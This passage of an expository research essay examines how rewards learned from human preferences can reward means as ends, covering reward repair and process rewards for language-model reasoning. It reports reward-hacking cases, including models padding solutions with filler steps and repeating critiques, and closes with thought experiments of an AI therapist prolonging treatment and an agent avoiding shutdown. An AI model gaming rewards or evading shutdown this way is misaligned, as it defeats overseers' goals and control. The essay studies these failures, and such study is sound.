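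Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state environment. If $M>(1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2)/(1-\epsilon^2)$, the same condition as for pure value, then every policy that is optimal under the learned reward has an average true reward of −1. The threshold is about 1.08 at $\epsilon=1/15$. With $M=20$, staying earns 16.765 of learned reward per step and cycling earns 2.097. Theorem 1 needed an extreme environment because it allowed the degree of conflation to be tiny, but an ordinary environment is enough here because the degree is 1.

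The assumption of unlimited data matters. If each unit of lead multiplied the odds by $e$, the person would prefer remaining in the common state about once in 19 million comparisons. No real dataset would contain such a choice, so the algorithm would learn that the instrumental goal is better but not by how much. The size of the gap it learned would then depend on other parts of training, such as a penalty on large rewards.

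### Longer clips dilute the value

Marklund and colleagues expect longer clips to produce some mixture of reward and value, but they give no formula for it. A worked case shows how the mixture can change with length. Let every clip have $n$ states, with $n$ at least 3, and let the person make two kinds of comparison:

- **From the common state:** remaining there throughout, against reaching the instrumental goal at the first step and staying there.
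- **From the instrumental goal:** staying there throughout, against moving on at once and then waiting in the common state.

In the first comparison, the person's scores differ by $16.765-(n-2)$, while the fitted scores differ by $(n-1)\,\hat r(\text{instrumental})$. Equating them, and doing the same for the second comparison, gives the learned reward

$$\hat r=\left(0,\ -1+\frac{17.765}{n-1},\ 20\right).$$

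The learned reward is correct everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it includes a bonus that shrinks as the clips get longer. The person counts reward at every step but counts the value of the future only once per clip, so fitting a reward to their choices spreads that value over $n-1$ steps.

| States per clip | Learned reward at instrumental goal | $\beta$ | Best policy under the learned reward |
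|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.88 | 0.49 | Stay at the instrumental goal |
| 5 | 3.44 | 0.25 | Stay at the instrumental goal |
| 8 | 1.54 | 0.14 | Stay at the instrumental goal |
| 9 | 1.22 | 0.12 | Cycle |
| 20 | −0.07 | 0.05 | Cycle |

Nine states are enough in this environment. With $M=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the same calculation gives 51, so no single length is safe for all environments.

The formula also depends on which clips the person sees. Suppose we add a comparison between staying at the instrumental goal and reaching the terminal goal in the last step. With three-state clips, the rewards above put the second clip ahead by 12.1, but the person's scores differ by only 2.1. No reward function fits all three comparisons, so the algorithm can only fit them approximately, and the rewards it learns depend on how often each pair appears.

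Marklund and Van Roy use this dependence to show that partial return can get a simple ordering wrong. In their example, two actions in the same state have rewards of 0 and 0.5. The first clip shows the worse action with an ending of value 1, and the second shows the better action with an ending of value −1. Reward plus ending value is 1 for the first clip and −0.5 for the second, so the person tends to pick the first. If this pair appears often enough, the algorithm learns that the worse action has the higher reward. Whoever selects the clips can therefore influence the learned reward without intending to.

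### Do people judge endings or decisions?

W. Bradley Knox and his co-authors gave a different account of human choices in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They suggest that people judge how good the decisions in a clip are. The score is the sum of the advantages of the actions taken, so a clip with only optimal actions scores zero and every mistake lowers the score. (They use the same quantity with its sign reversed and call it regret.)

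One of their examples is a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one clip, the car heads straight for the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. Partial return favours the first clip because only the scrape is penalised, while advantage favours the second.

Bootstrapped return does too, and the two accounts are more similar than they look. If each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, the values of the states in the middle of a clip cancel when we add up the advantages. For clips of equal length, the sum is then the reward along the way, plus the value of the last state, minus the value of the first, up to a constant. If the clips also start in the same state and the person's beliefs are correct, the two accounts predict the same choices.

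The accounts differ when an action's outcome depends on chance. In the common state, "move" often fails. Someone who judges the decision regards a failed attempt as no worse than a successful one, since the decision was the same, while someone who judges by where the clip ends rates the successful attempt 16.765 higher. The accounts also differ when clips start in different states, because only advantage subtracts the value of the starting state.

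Knox and his co-authors tested their account on people recruited online, who learned to play a game in which a delivery van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. The van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, with small costs and bonuses on the way. The researchers explained all rewards in dollars. After removing participants who seemed not to understand the task, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

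They scored each model by its average log loss, where lower is better. A coin toss scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and advantage scored 0.57. These scores correspond to giving the choice people actually made a typical probability of 50%, 54% and 57%. The improvement is real but small, and much of human choice remains unpredictable under either model. More direct evidence comes from comparing pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. People still leaned towards the clip in which the van's position had improved more, so they were evidently taking the future into account.

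*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports the same tendency in later experiments. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In one experiment, advantage fitted the choices of people with no special training better than partial return fitted the choices of people trained to use it.

Most of these tests used games without chance, where the advantage and bootstrapped-return accounts largely coincide. One test added chance through tunnels that send the van to a random exit. The researchers changed the question to steer people towards judging either decisions or expected outcomes. With only ten people in each group, neither question produced a statistically significant shift in the intended direction.

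Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave the bootstrapped-return model to future work. Their participants also learned the rules and rewards before choosing, so their beliefs about value were probably fairly accurate. There is therefore good human evidence that people consider what happens after a clip ends, but only weak evidence on whether they judge a clip by where it ends or by the decisions made in it. It also remains unclear what happens when their beliefs about value are badly wrong.

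### When advantage becomes the reward

The two accounts lead to different proxies. If people choose by advantage, an algorithm that assumes they choose by partial return will learn the advantage function and then treat it as reward. Using exact advantages as reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* gives a short proof.

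In every state, the best action has an advantage of zero and all others have a negative advantage. An agent that receives advantage as reward can therefore get a total of at most zero, and it gets zero only if it always takes a best action. This holds for any discount factor, since a discounted sum of zeros is still zero.

In the three-state example, cycling then earns 0 per step, staying in the common state earns −1.118, and staying at the instrumental goal earns −2.118. Each figure is 1.118 below the true average, so the ranking of the policies stays the same. Marklund and Van Roy prove this more generally for the advantages of any policy, even a poor one, as long as those advantages come from correct beliefs about the environment.

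The same choices can produce either the harmless proxy or the disastrous one, depending on the kind of reward function the algorithm fits. Theorem 2 assumes one number per state, and such a reward function can fit the choices only by giving each state its value. An algorithm that fits a separate number for each action can instead learn that moving on from the instrumental goal is better than staying by 2.118, which is the correct difference in advantage.

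But if the two clips in every pair start in the same state, such comparisons don't determine how the numbers in one state relate to those in another. Suppose the fitted numbers are 2.5 too high for both actions at the instrumental goal, so that moving scores 2.5 and staying scores 0.382. An agent that takes the action with the highest number will move on, as it should, but one that maximises the long-run average will stay, because staying earns 0.382 per step and cycling earns only 2.5/17, or 0.147.

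Comparisons between clips with different starts could settle the matter, but only if people subtract the value of the start, as potential shaping does. One step of staying at the instrumental goal then scores −1. If people instead judge by bootstrapped return, that step scores 15.765, and the agent will again prefer to stay there.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* tested what happens when the fit is imperfect. Its experiments used artificial choices generated by advantage in 90 small grid worlds, with 1,080 runs that varied the number of comparisons, the length of the clips and the noise. Each run compared an agent that took the action with the highest learned advantage to one that treated the learned advantages as rewards to accumulate.

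The two agents performed equally well in all but 75 runs. For those runs, the researchers looked at the total learned advantage around loops, which are stretches of behaviour that return to where they began. If some loop has a positive total, an agent that accumulates learned advantage can go round it forever and never finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish, even in a task where it should keep going. The sign of these totals predicted which agent would do better in 73 runs, and in the other two both agents were close to optimal.

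When the researchers shifted the scores so that the best action in every state had a score of exactly zero, the difference disappeared in all 90 worlds. They advise against this shift in practice because it could change the optimal policies if people had actually been choosing by partial return. A milder fix was to include steps after the end of the episode in the clips, which moved the best scores closer to zero but not all the way.

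However, a standard learning algorithm learned faster from the approximate advantages than from the true reward, because advantage immediately measures how good the agent's last action was. The researchers conclude that the mistake is usually not ruinous and may explain why the standard method works as well as it does. They still recommend taking the highest-scoring action directly, which avoids both the loops and the extra training.

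When the researchers made that recommendation in 2023, developers of chat models were already doing something close to it. Methods such as the one behind the first version of ChatGPT trained a model to maximise the learned score of its next reply, as if the conversation ended there. Ignoring the rest of the conversation needs a justification if the score is a reward, but not if it is an advantage, because an advantage already accounts for the reply's later consequences. The computation is the same under both readings. The distinction would matter if someone added up the learned scores over a long task, because a bonus for promising situations could then accumulate.

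### Fitting reward and value together

Marklund and Van Roy propose adding the missing term to the model. Their algorithm fits a reward $r$ and a value $V$ together, scoring each clip by its bootstrapped return. After training, it discards $V$ and gives the agent only $r$.

Their Alignment Theorem shows that this works under two premises. First, some reward function expresses what the person wants over the long run. Second, she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the whole future she imagines following from it. Then some pair $(r,V)$ accounts for all her preferences between clips, and in any such pair, $r$ alone expresses what she wants over the long run. This holds even if her picture of the future is completely wrong, because the errors end up in $V$.

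Fitting both a reward function and a value function requires data that can separate them. In the two-state comparisons of Theorem 2, the reward at the shared start cancels and only value remains. Fitting both functions to that data would show that the choices reflect value, but would provide no information about reward. Separating the two requires clips of more than two states, or clips with different starts.

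One can also choose the pairs so that value cancels instead. If both clips end in the same state, its value counts equally for both, and even the standard method learns from reward alone. Letting them start in the same state as well is safer, because then it doesn't matter whether people subtract the value of the start. In the three-state example, two comparisons of this kind recover the true reward:

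- **From the common state back to it:** remaining there throughout scores 0, and a trip through both goals scores −1 + 20 = 19.
- **From the instrumental goal to the common state:** moving on at once scores 19, and waiting one extra step first scores 18.

Here each clip has four states, and the last state has a value of zero. The second comparison shows that a step at the instrumental goal is worth 1 less than a step in the common state. Given that, the first comparison shows that a step at the terminal goal is worth 20 more than a step in the common state. If the clips started in different states and people did subtract the values of those states, the standard method would learn the wrong rewards. A comparison between three-state clips that all end in the common state would put both goals 1.118 above the common state, and the agent would stay at the instrumental goal.

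Marklund and Van Roy tested the joint fit on the five-by-five grid from earlier, where two simulated people share a goal but disagree about whether the robot can pass through walls. Each person compared pairs of short clips of random movement. The researchers left out all pairs whose clips ended in the same state, to make the problem harder. They rescaled the learned rewards to between 0 and 1 and measured the root mean squared error.

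The algorithm recovered the same reward function for both people, despite their different beliefs. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1, which is a lot for a grid with 25 cells. An error of 0.1 may also hide a large mistake, since the error would be 0.1 if 24 cells were exactly right and the last were off by 0.5. In this grid the robot would still go to the corner, where it can stay and collect 1 per step, but such an error could be serious in an environment like the three-state example.

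Learning slowed considerably when the researchers multiplied the first person's values by two, four or eight, because differences in value then far outweighed differences in reward. Using only clips with the same final state sped up learning, most when the values were large. The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, so the test shows that the algorithm can recover a reward under ideal conditions, but it isn't evidence that real people choose this way.

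The stronger argument for the joint fit is that it tolerates mistakes about how people choose. Marklund and Van Roy summarise which combinations produce a reward that matches the person's preferences, given unlimited data:

| People choose by | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes advantage | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
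| Advantage | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

"No" means that success isn't guaranteed, though the standard method can still succeed, as it does with the nine-state clips above. The last column follows from the others because partial return is bootstrapped return with a value of zero everywhere, so the joint fit includes it as a special case. The joint fit also includes choices by advantage, with the advantages in place of the reward.

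The following example illustrates the first "No" in the middle column. Suppose staying in a good state gives a slightly negative reward and leaving it gives zero, but leaving leads to a bad state where every step gives a reward of −1. A person who compares one-step clips only by the reward within them will slightly prefer leaving. If an algorithm treats her preference as a judgment about decisions, it will infer that leaving is the right decision.

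No method in the table corrects for people who judge decisions from false beliefs. A person who thinks the robot can pass through the left wall to reach treasure will approve of it pushing against that wall. Her choices then imply a high advantage for an action that achieves nothing, and the methods have no separate term to account for the error. Whether people judge endings or decisions therefore matters in practice, and the experiments on human choices haven't settled which they do.

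### Changing the people instead of the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead try to make people choose the way the algorithm assumes. Teaching ten people to calculate partial return made their choices follow it significantly more closely, and the effect carried over to a new game with different rewards. Just asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" also had a small but significant effect, with nine people in each group.

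The results for the learned rewards were mixed. The reworded question led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the neutral one. But after training in the original game, the choices that followed partial return most closely produced comparatively poor reward functions, which the researchers attribute to partial return leaving parts of the reward function undetermined by the data. People can also be wrong about immediate outcomes, and outside a game with a published list of rewards, nobody can check whether they added up the rewards correctly.

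Applying either remedy to language models is harder still. Marklund and Van Roy assume that a person's reward depends on states the algorithm can observe, but Van Roy points out that the person may be keeping track of something else in their mind, so the algorithm would also have to learn those states. When people compare two answers to a single prompt, their choices determine only the sum of an answer's reward and the value of the conversation it leads to, because the two always occur together. Separating them would take comparisons of conversations with several turns, which developers have not yet widely built into training, as far as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues know.

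## Where rewarding the means has gone wrong, and attempts at repair

Designers rewarded agents for means long before anyone defined conflation. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for moving closer. According to Marklund and colleagues, it learned to circle the goal at varying distances and never arrived. They also cite a boat race that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described in 2016. The designers wanted fast laps but rewarded the boat for hitting targets along the course. It drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without completing the lap.

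Both agents could repeat the rewarded step, and neither was penalized for undoing it. Suppose the bicycle earns 1 for every metre it moves towards the goal and nothing for moving away. A loop that goes 5 metres towards the goal and 5 metres back then earns 5, and the agent can repeat it forever. Potential shaping, with the negative of the distance to the goal as the potential, would also subtract 1 for every metre the bicycle moves away, so the loop would earn nothing.

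Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's 1998 textbook warned designers not to use reward to tell an agent *how* to reach its goal, since it might then achieve subgoals without reaching the goal. Designers still reward progress because doing so speeds up learning.

Learned rewards can go wrong in the same way. In 2018 Borja Ibarz and others trained agents to play Atari games with reward functions learned from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key, and needs the key to complete the level. Completing the level ends the game, so no further reward is possible. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. This is close to the three-state example, except that the agent can reach the terminal goal only once.

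Private Eye, another of the games, is a less clear case. The agent collected learned reward by moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, without catching him. Standing under the window is a means to a catch, so rewarding it looks like conflation. But the agent sometimes jumped and missed, and Marklund and colleagues infer that the learned reward function also rewarded *almost* catching the suspect, which they treat as a separate phenomenon. Plausibly, a near miss looks so much like a catch that the reward function didn't distinguish them. An agent that has just missed is no closer to success than before the jump, so value doesn't explain the extra reward.

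### Repairing a reward instead of replacing it

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe an agent that has 100 steps to water the tomatoes in a small grid world. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. A hand-written proxy reward also rewards the agent for standing at a sprinkler, which makes the tomatoes look watered. An agent trained on this proxy goes to the sprinkler and stays there.

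Learning a reward from scratch produced a different failure. After 1,800 comparisons between runs, the learned reward function rewarded the agent whenever it entered a tomato's cell, and the agent stayed at one tomato. Runs that visited more tomatoes had always won the comparisons, which is consistent with rewarding either every visit or only first visits.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this a conflation of instrumental and terminal goals. I think the cause is different, although the behaviour resembles waiting at the top of the ladder. They simulated the preferences from the true return of complete runs, so anticipated reward couldn't affect the comparisons. An already watered tomato also isn't a means to anything. The simpler explanation is that the data didn't distinguish between two reward functions, and the algorithm learned the wrong one.

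Their own method keeps the hand-written proxy and learns a correction $g$ for each transition:

$$\hat r_{\text{new}}(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

In each round, the method trains an agent on the current reward and collects preferences between the agent's runs and those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. It then refits the reward correction using all preferences collected so far.

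If the proxy ranks two runs wrongly, the correction could either raise the reward of the better run or lower that of the worse one. The method favours lowering, on the assumption that flawed proxies usually pay too much for something. It does this by adding two penalties to the standard loss $L_{\text{pref}}$:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\underset{\text{ranked correctly}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\underset{\text{ranked wrongly}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big].$$

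Here $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a run $\tau$, and the original proxy determines which pairs count as correctly or wrongly ranked. The first penalty discourages changes to pairs the proxy already ranked correctly. The second discourages changes to the better run, so most of the correction falls on the worse one. The weights on both penalties shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows.

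The three-state example shows that correcting a single reward may be enough. Under the proxy $(0, 9, 20)$, the agent stays at the instrumental goal, and the person prefers the run of a reference policy that stays in the common state. Lowering the 9 to any number between −20 and 0 makes cycling the best policy. But if the correction goes below −20, the agent will stay in the common state too. Its runs then look exactly like the reference runs, so further comparisons can't reveal the error.

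Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example in which the method stops at a policy that beats the reference policy but isn't optimal. They prove that once the agent's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but the proof assumes preferences without noise and a comparison of every pair of runs. The guarantee is also weak if the reference policy is poor.

They tested the method on four tasks with known flaws in the proxy:

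| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Resulting behaviour | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | Pays for standing at the sprinkler | Stays at the sprinkler | 361 |
| Merging traffic | Counts average speed instead of commute time | Blocks the on-ramp so that highway traffic stays fast | 361 |
| Giving insulin | Counts the cost of treatment instead of health risk | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
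| Setting lockdown rules | Leaves out the political cost | Keeps strict rules when infections are low | 6,241 |

The traffic proxy comes closest to rewarding a means as if it were the end, because speed is a means to a short commute. The other proxies have different kinds of flaws, so the full set tests reward repair in general.

After two rounds, the repaired rewards led to much better policies than any baseline in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, the traffic task, the method did about as well as learning a reward from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every baseline on all four tasks. With nine random seeds per method, its lead over each baseline was statistically significant in at least one round for every task except traffic. No baseline was significantly ahead at any point after the comparisons began.

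One of the baselines also added a correction to the proxy, but fitted it with the standard loss and compared only the agent's own runs. In the grid world, that agent passed three tomatoes on its way to the sprinkler. Runs that visited more of these three were preferred, so the correction raised the reward there, and the agent never explored the rest of the garden. The reference policy prevents this by showing behaviour that the proxy wouldn't have led to. A randomly initialised reference policy worked almost as well, so the behaviour needn't be good.

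The starting proxy has to contain some information. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced it with a random neural network in the grid world, the method didn't reach near-optimal performance. Doubling the noise in the preferences also hurt performance. In the insulin task, an agent that trained on the repaired reward for much longer than usual eventually got worse, so the repaired reward could still be exploited.

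A bigger limitation is that no person took part. It is hard to imagine anyone comparing 6,241 pairs of lockdown histories once, let alone in every round. The simulated preferences mostly covered complete runs, where nothing comes afterwards, so future value can't affect the choice. For insulin, though, the researchers cut each run into three segments. A doctor comparing two segments would surely consider the patient's condition at the end of each, which the simulated preferences ignored.

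A designer can also look for means before training starts. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes listing a task's objectives and asking why each one matters, until only fundamental objectives remain. For a car journey, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimise time". Asking the same question about the boat race would have shown that its targets were a means.

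However, a later step can reintroduce means. To keep the reward function easy to measure, the procedure may replace a quantity with its causes, and a cause of a good outcome is a means to it. The replacement has to include every known cause, so traffic alone couldn't replace journey time if route length also mattered. It may still omit causes that nobody thought of. Shi and Knox cover only the procedure and its theory, so the approach still needs tests with trained agents.

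### Adding up scores for reasoning steps

Developers have made the same mistake when training language models to solve maths problems. The plain reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward model adds feedback by scoring each step of a solution. Developers can train one on human judgments of whether each step is correct, or they can estimate how likely a step is to lead to a correct answer by having a language model finish the solution from there several times.

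Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, labelled reasoning steps automatically. They sampled eight completions from each partial solution and labelled the latest step correct if at least one completion reached the right answer. If each completion succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of that label is $1-(1-p)^8$. This is about 34% for $p=5\%$ and 90% for $p=25\%$, so a step can get a high score even when most completions from it fail.

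When the only true reward is for a correct answer, the value of a partial solution is the chance that it will lead to one. The step scores are therefore a distorted estimate of value. Adding them up as reward means the model is rewarded for being in a promising position at every step it writes.

In one solution, the model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97, and then produced steps consisting of a single word or an emoji. Some of these scored only 0.12 or 0.13, but every score is positive, so even a worthless step increased the total. The total reached 146, compared with 5 for a correct answer. Whenever an agent controls the length of an episode, a positive reward for each step gives it an incentive to prolong the episode.

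The effect on accuracy was severe. These are results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a standard set of competition maths problems:

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| Correct answers, plus one learned score at the end | 30.57% |
| Correct answers, plus summed step scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answers, plus Clip | 30.30% |
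| Correct answers, plus Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answers, plus Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The 11.16% comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because performance dropped sharply later. A learned score given to the model once, at the end, did not cause this drop.

Gao and colleagues propose two repairs, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so a step that scores below the threshold gets a negative reward and every other step gets zero. Delta gives step $k$ a reward of $q_k - q_{k+1}$, where $q_k$ is the score after step $k$. In a solution with $K$ steps, the next-to-last step instead gets its full score, $q_{K-1}$, and the last step gets only the reward for a correct answer. The score-based rewards sum to $q_1$ because the other terms cancel.

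Delta is similar but not identical to potential shaping. Shaping with the score as the potential would reward each step by the change in score, $q_k - q_{k-1}$, and subtract the final potential at the end. These rewards sum to $-q_0$, where $q_0$ is the score of the problem alone, so nothing the model writes can change the total.

Take a solution with $q_0 = 0.5$ and step scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, and compare it with the same solution after the model has inserted ten filler steps, each with a score of 0.9, before the last one:

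| Rule | Total for the short solution | Total with ten filler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Summed scores | 3.15 | 12.15 |
| Clip, threshold 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Delta | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Potential shaping | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With summed scores, the filler earns 9 and a correct answer earns 5, so the model would score higher with a padded wrong solution than with a short correct one. The other rules remove this incentive.

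Delta leaves over the score of the opening step, which can still change the ranking of policies. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 5. One opening step scores 0.9 and leads to a correct answer half the time, while another scores 0.3 and leads to one 60% of the time. The expected totals are $0.9 + 2.5 = 3.4$ and $0.3 + 3.0 = 3.3$, so the opening that leads to fewer correct answers gets the higher total. This requires the scores to be badly wrong about the openings, but learned scores can be.

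Later steps are also affected somewhat. Standard training algorithms credit a step only with the rewards that arrive at that step or afterwards. Under Delta, these add up to the step's own score plus the reward for a correct answer, so a high score increases the step's credit, but only once. Under shaping, they add up to $-q_{k-1}$ plus the reward for a correct answer, and the step can't affect $q_{k-1}$. The scores then act as a running baseline that can reduce noise in training without changing its goal.

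The table of accuracies suggests that the repairs mainly prevent damage. Delta alone gained 0.1 percentage points over training on correct answers, and both repairs together gained 0.86. The strongest model in the study, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, improved only from 83.30% to 83.38%.

### Other rules and their side effects

Summed scores can fail even when they don't estimate the chance of success. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on human judgments of correctness. Training on the summed scores collapsed almost at once. In one example, three opening steps planned the solution and scored well, while several later steps contained errors and scored badly. The update made planning more likely and solving less likely, so the model learned to plan without solving anything.

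A correct step is only a means to a correct answer, so rewarding correct steps is the same mistake in the everyday sense. It fits the definition of conflation less neatly, because correctness and value are different quantities, and a correct remark can be useless.

One remedy is to judge a solution by its lowest-scoring step. Each step up to and including that one receives the lowest score as its return, and each later step receives zero. Adding steps therefore can't raise a solution's score. With this rule, training on step scores alone reached about the same accuracy as rewarding correct answers, in about 30% as many training steps. The best model also received a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems, and averaged 53.3% on five maths benchmarks.

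Taking the minimum can instead push the model toward fewer steps. If every step has an independent 10% chance of a bad score, a one-step solution avoids bad scores 90% of the time and a ten-step solution only 35% of the time. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues saw models shrink their answers to a single step, or to none. They attribute some other collapses to long, repetitive answers that the automatic checker wrongly accepted.

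Averaging step scores can lead models to write too many steps or too few. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models split simple operations into many small steps when the average step score made up 40% of the reward. A solution with three correct steps and one error averages 75%, but splitting the three correct steps into twelve raises the average to 92%. Under another rule, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into one step to get a perfect score.

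The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version in which the reward for each step is the logarithm of its estimated probability of being correct. This logarithm is never positive, so adding filler can't raise the total reward. But ten steps at 95% receive about −0.51 in total, while a single one receives −0.05, which again favours short solutions. The textbook also warns that a model may learn to write steps that sound correct while becoming less reliable.

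A similar problem has appeared outside maths. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that writes critiques of answers and earns a process reward when its critiques match human ones. Late in training, it repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell. The fix was to instruct the system that compares the critiques to check for repetition first. This closes one loophole but doesn't change the underlying rule that rewarded repetition.

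Some attempts to reward the means failed before a model could exploit the reward. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes trials of many process rewards, including scores from a language model and rule-based checks of intermediate results. None gave a useful training signal for any of the three model sizes on either of the two datasets. Rewards that seemed plausible for linear algebra also differed a lot from those for logic. The case for process rewards is therefore weaker than their appeal suggests.

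### Cases that remain hypothetical

None of these training studies, from the bicycle to the language models, reports a degree of conflation. Computing one for a deployed assistant would require the true reward, which nobody knows. The studies measured behaviour and true performance, and as an explanation, conflation fits some of the results better than others.

Marklund and colleagues offer thought experiments about more serious settings, including one about an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often expose a patient to a thought that triggers her compulsion and ask her to resist it, at first for perhaps a minute and later for longer. Suppose developers learn a reward function from choices between transcripts of professional therapy. It will probably reward short periods of abstention, because they are a good sign. But a cured patient leaves and generates no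 more reward, so the AI therapist may get the most reward by producing one short abstention after another and never moving on.

A sensible provider would notice this and correct it. Marklund and colleagues reply that the system might then pursue another intermediate goal, which would need its own correction. The example also applies only to a system that maximises reward over a whole course of treatment. A system that maximised only the score of its next reply would have no incentive to keep the patient from recovering, although it might still provide poor therapy.

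Their other thought experiment concerns shutdown. The usual worry is that an agent will resist being switched off because it couldn't then achieve its goal, whatever that is. Here, the person's only goal is for the agent to shut down. Steps towards shutdown are valuable as means to that goal, and a proxy that conflates means with ends rewards them for their own sake. Because shutting down ends the reward, the agent may prefer to keep taking such steps without ever finishing.

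Marklund and colleagues describe this as an agent that treats self-preservation as an end in itself. I don't think that is quite right, since the proxy rewards the steps and staying on only lets the agent take more of them. The example is still instructive because the agent avoids shutdown even though nobody gave it any other task. The example also depends on the steps being repeatable. An agent that can reopen a program can collect the reward for closing it again, unless reopening it subtracts as much reward as closing it added.
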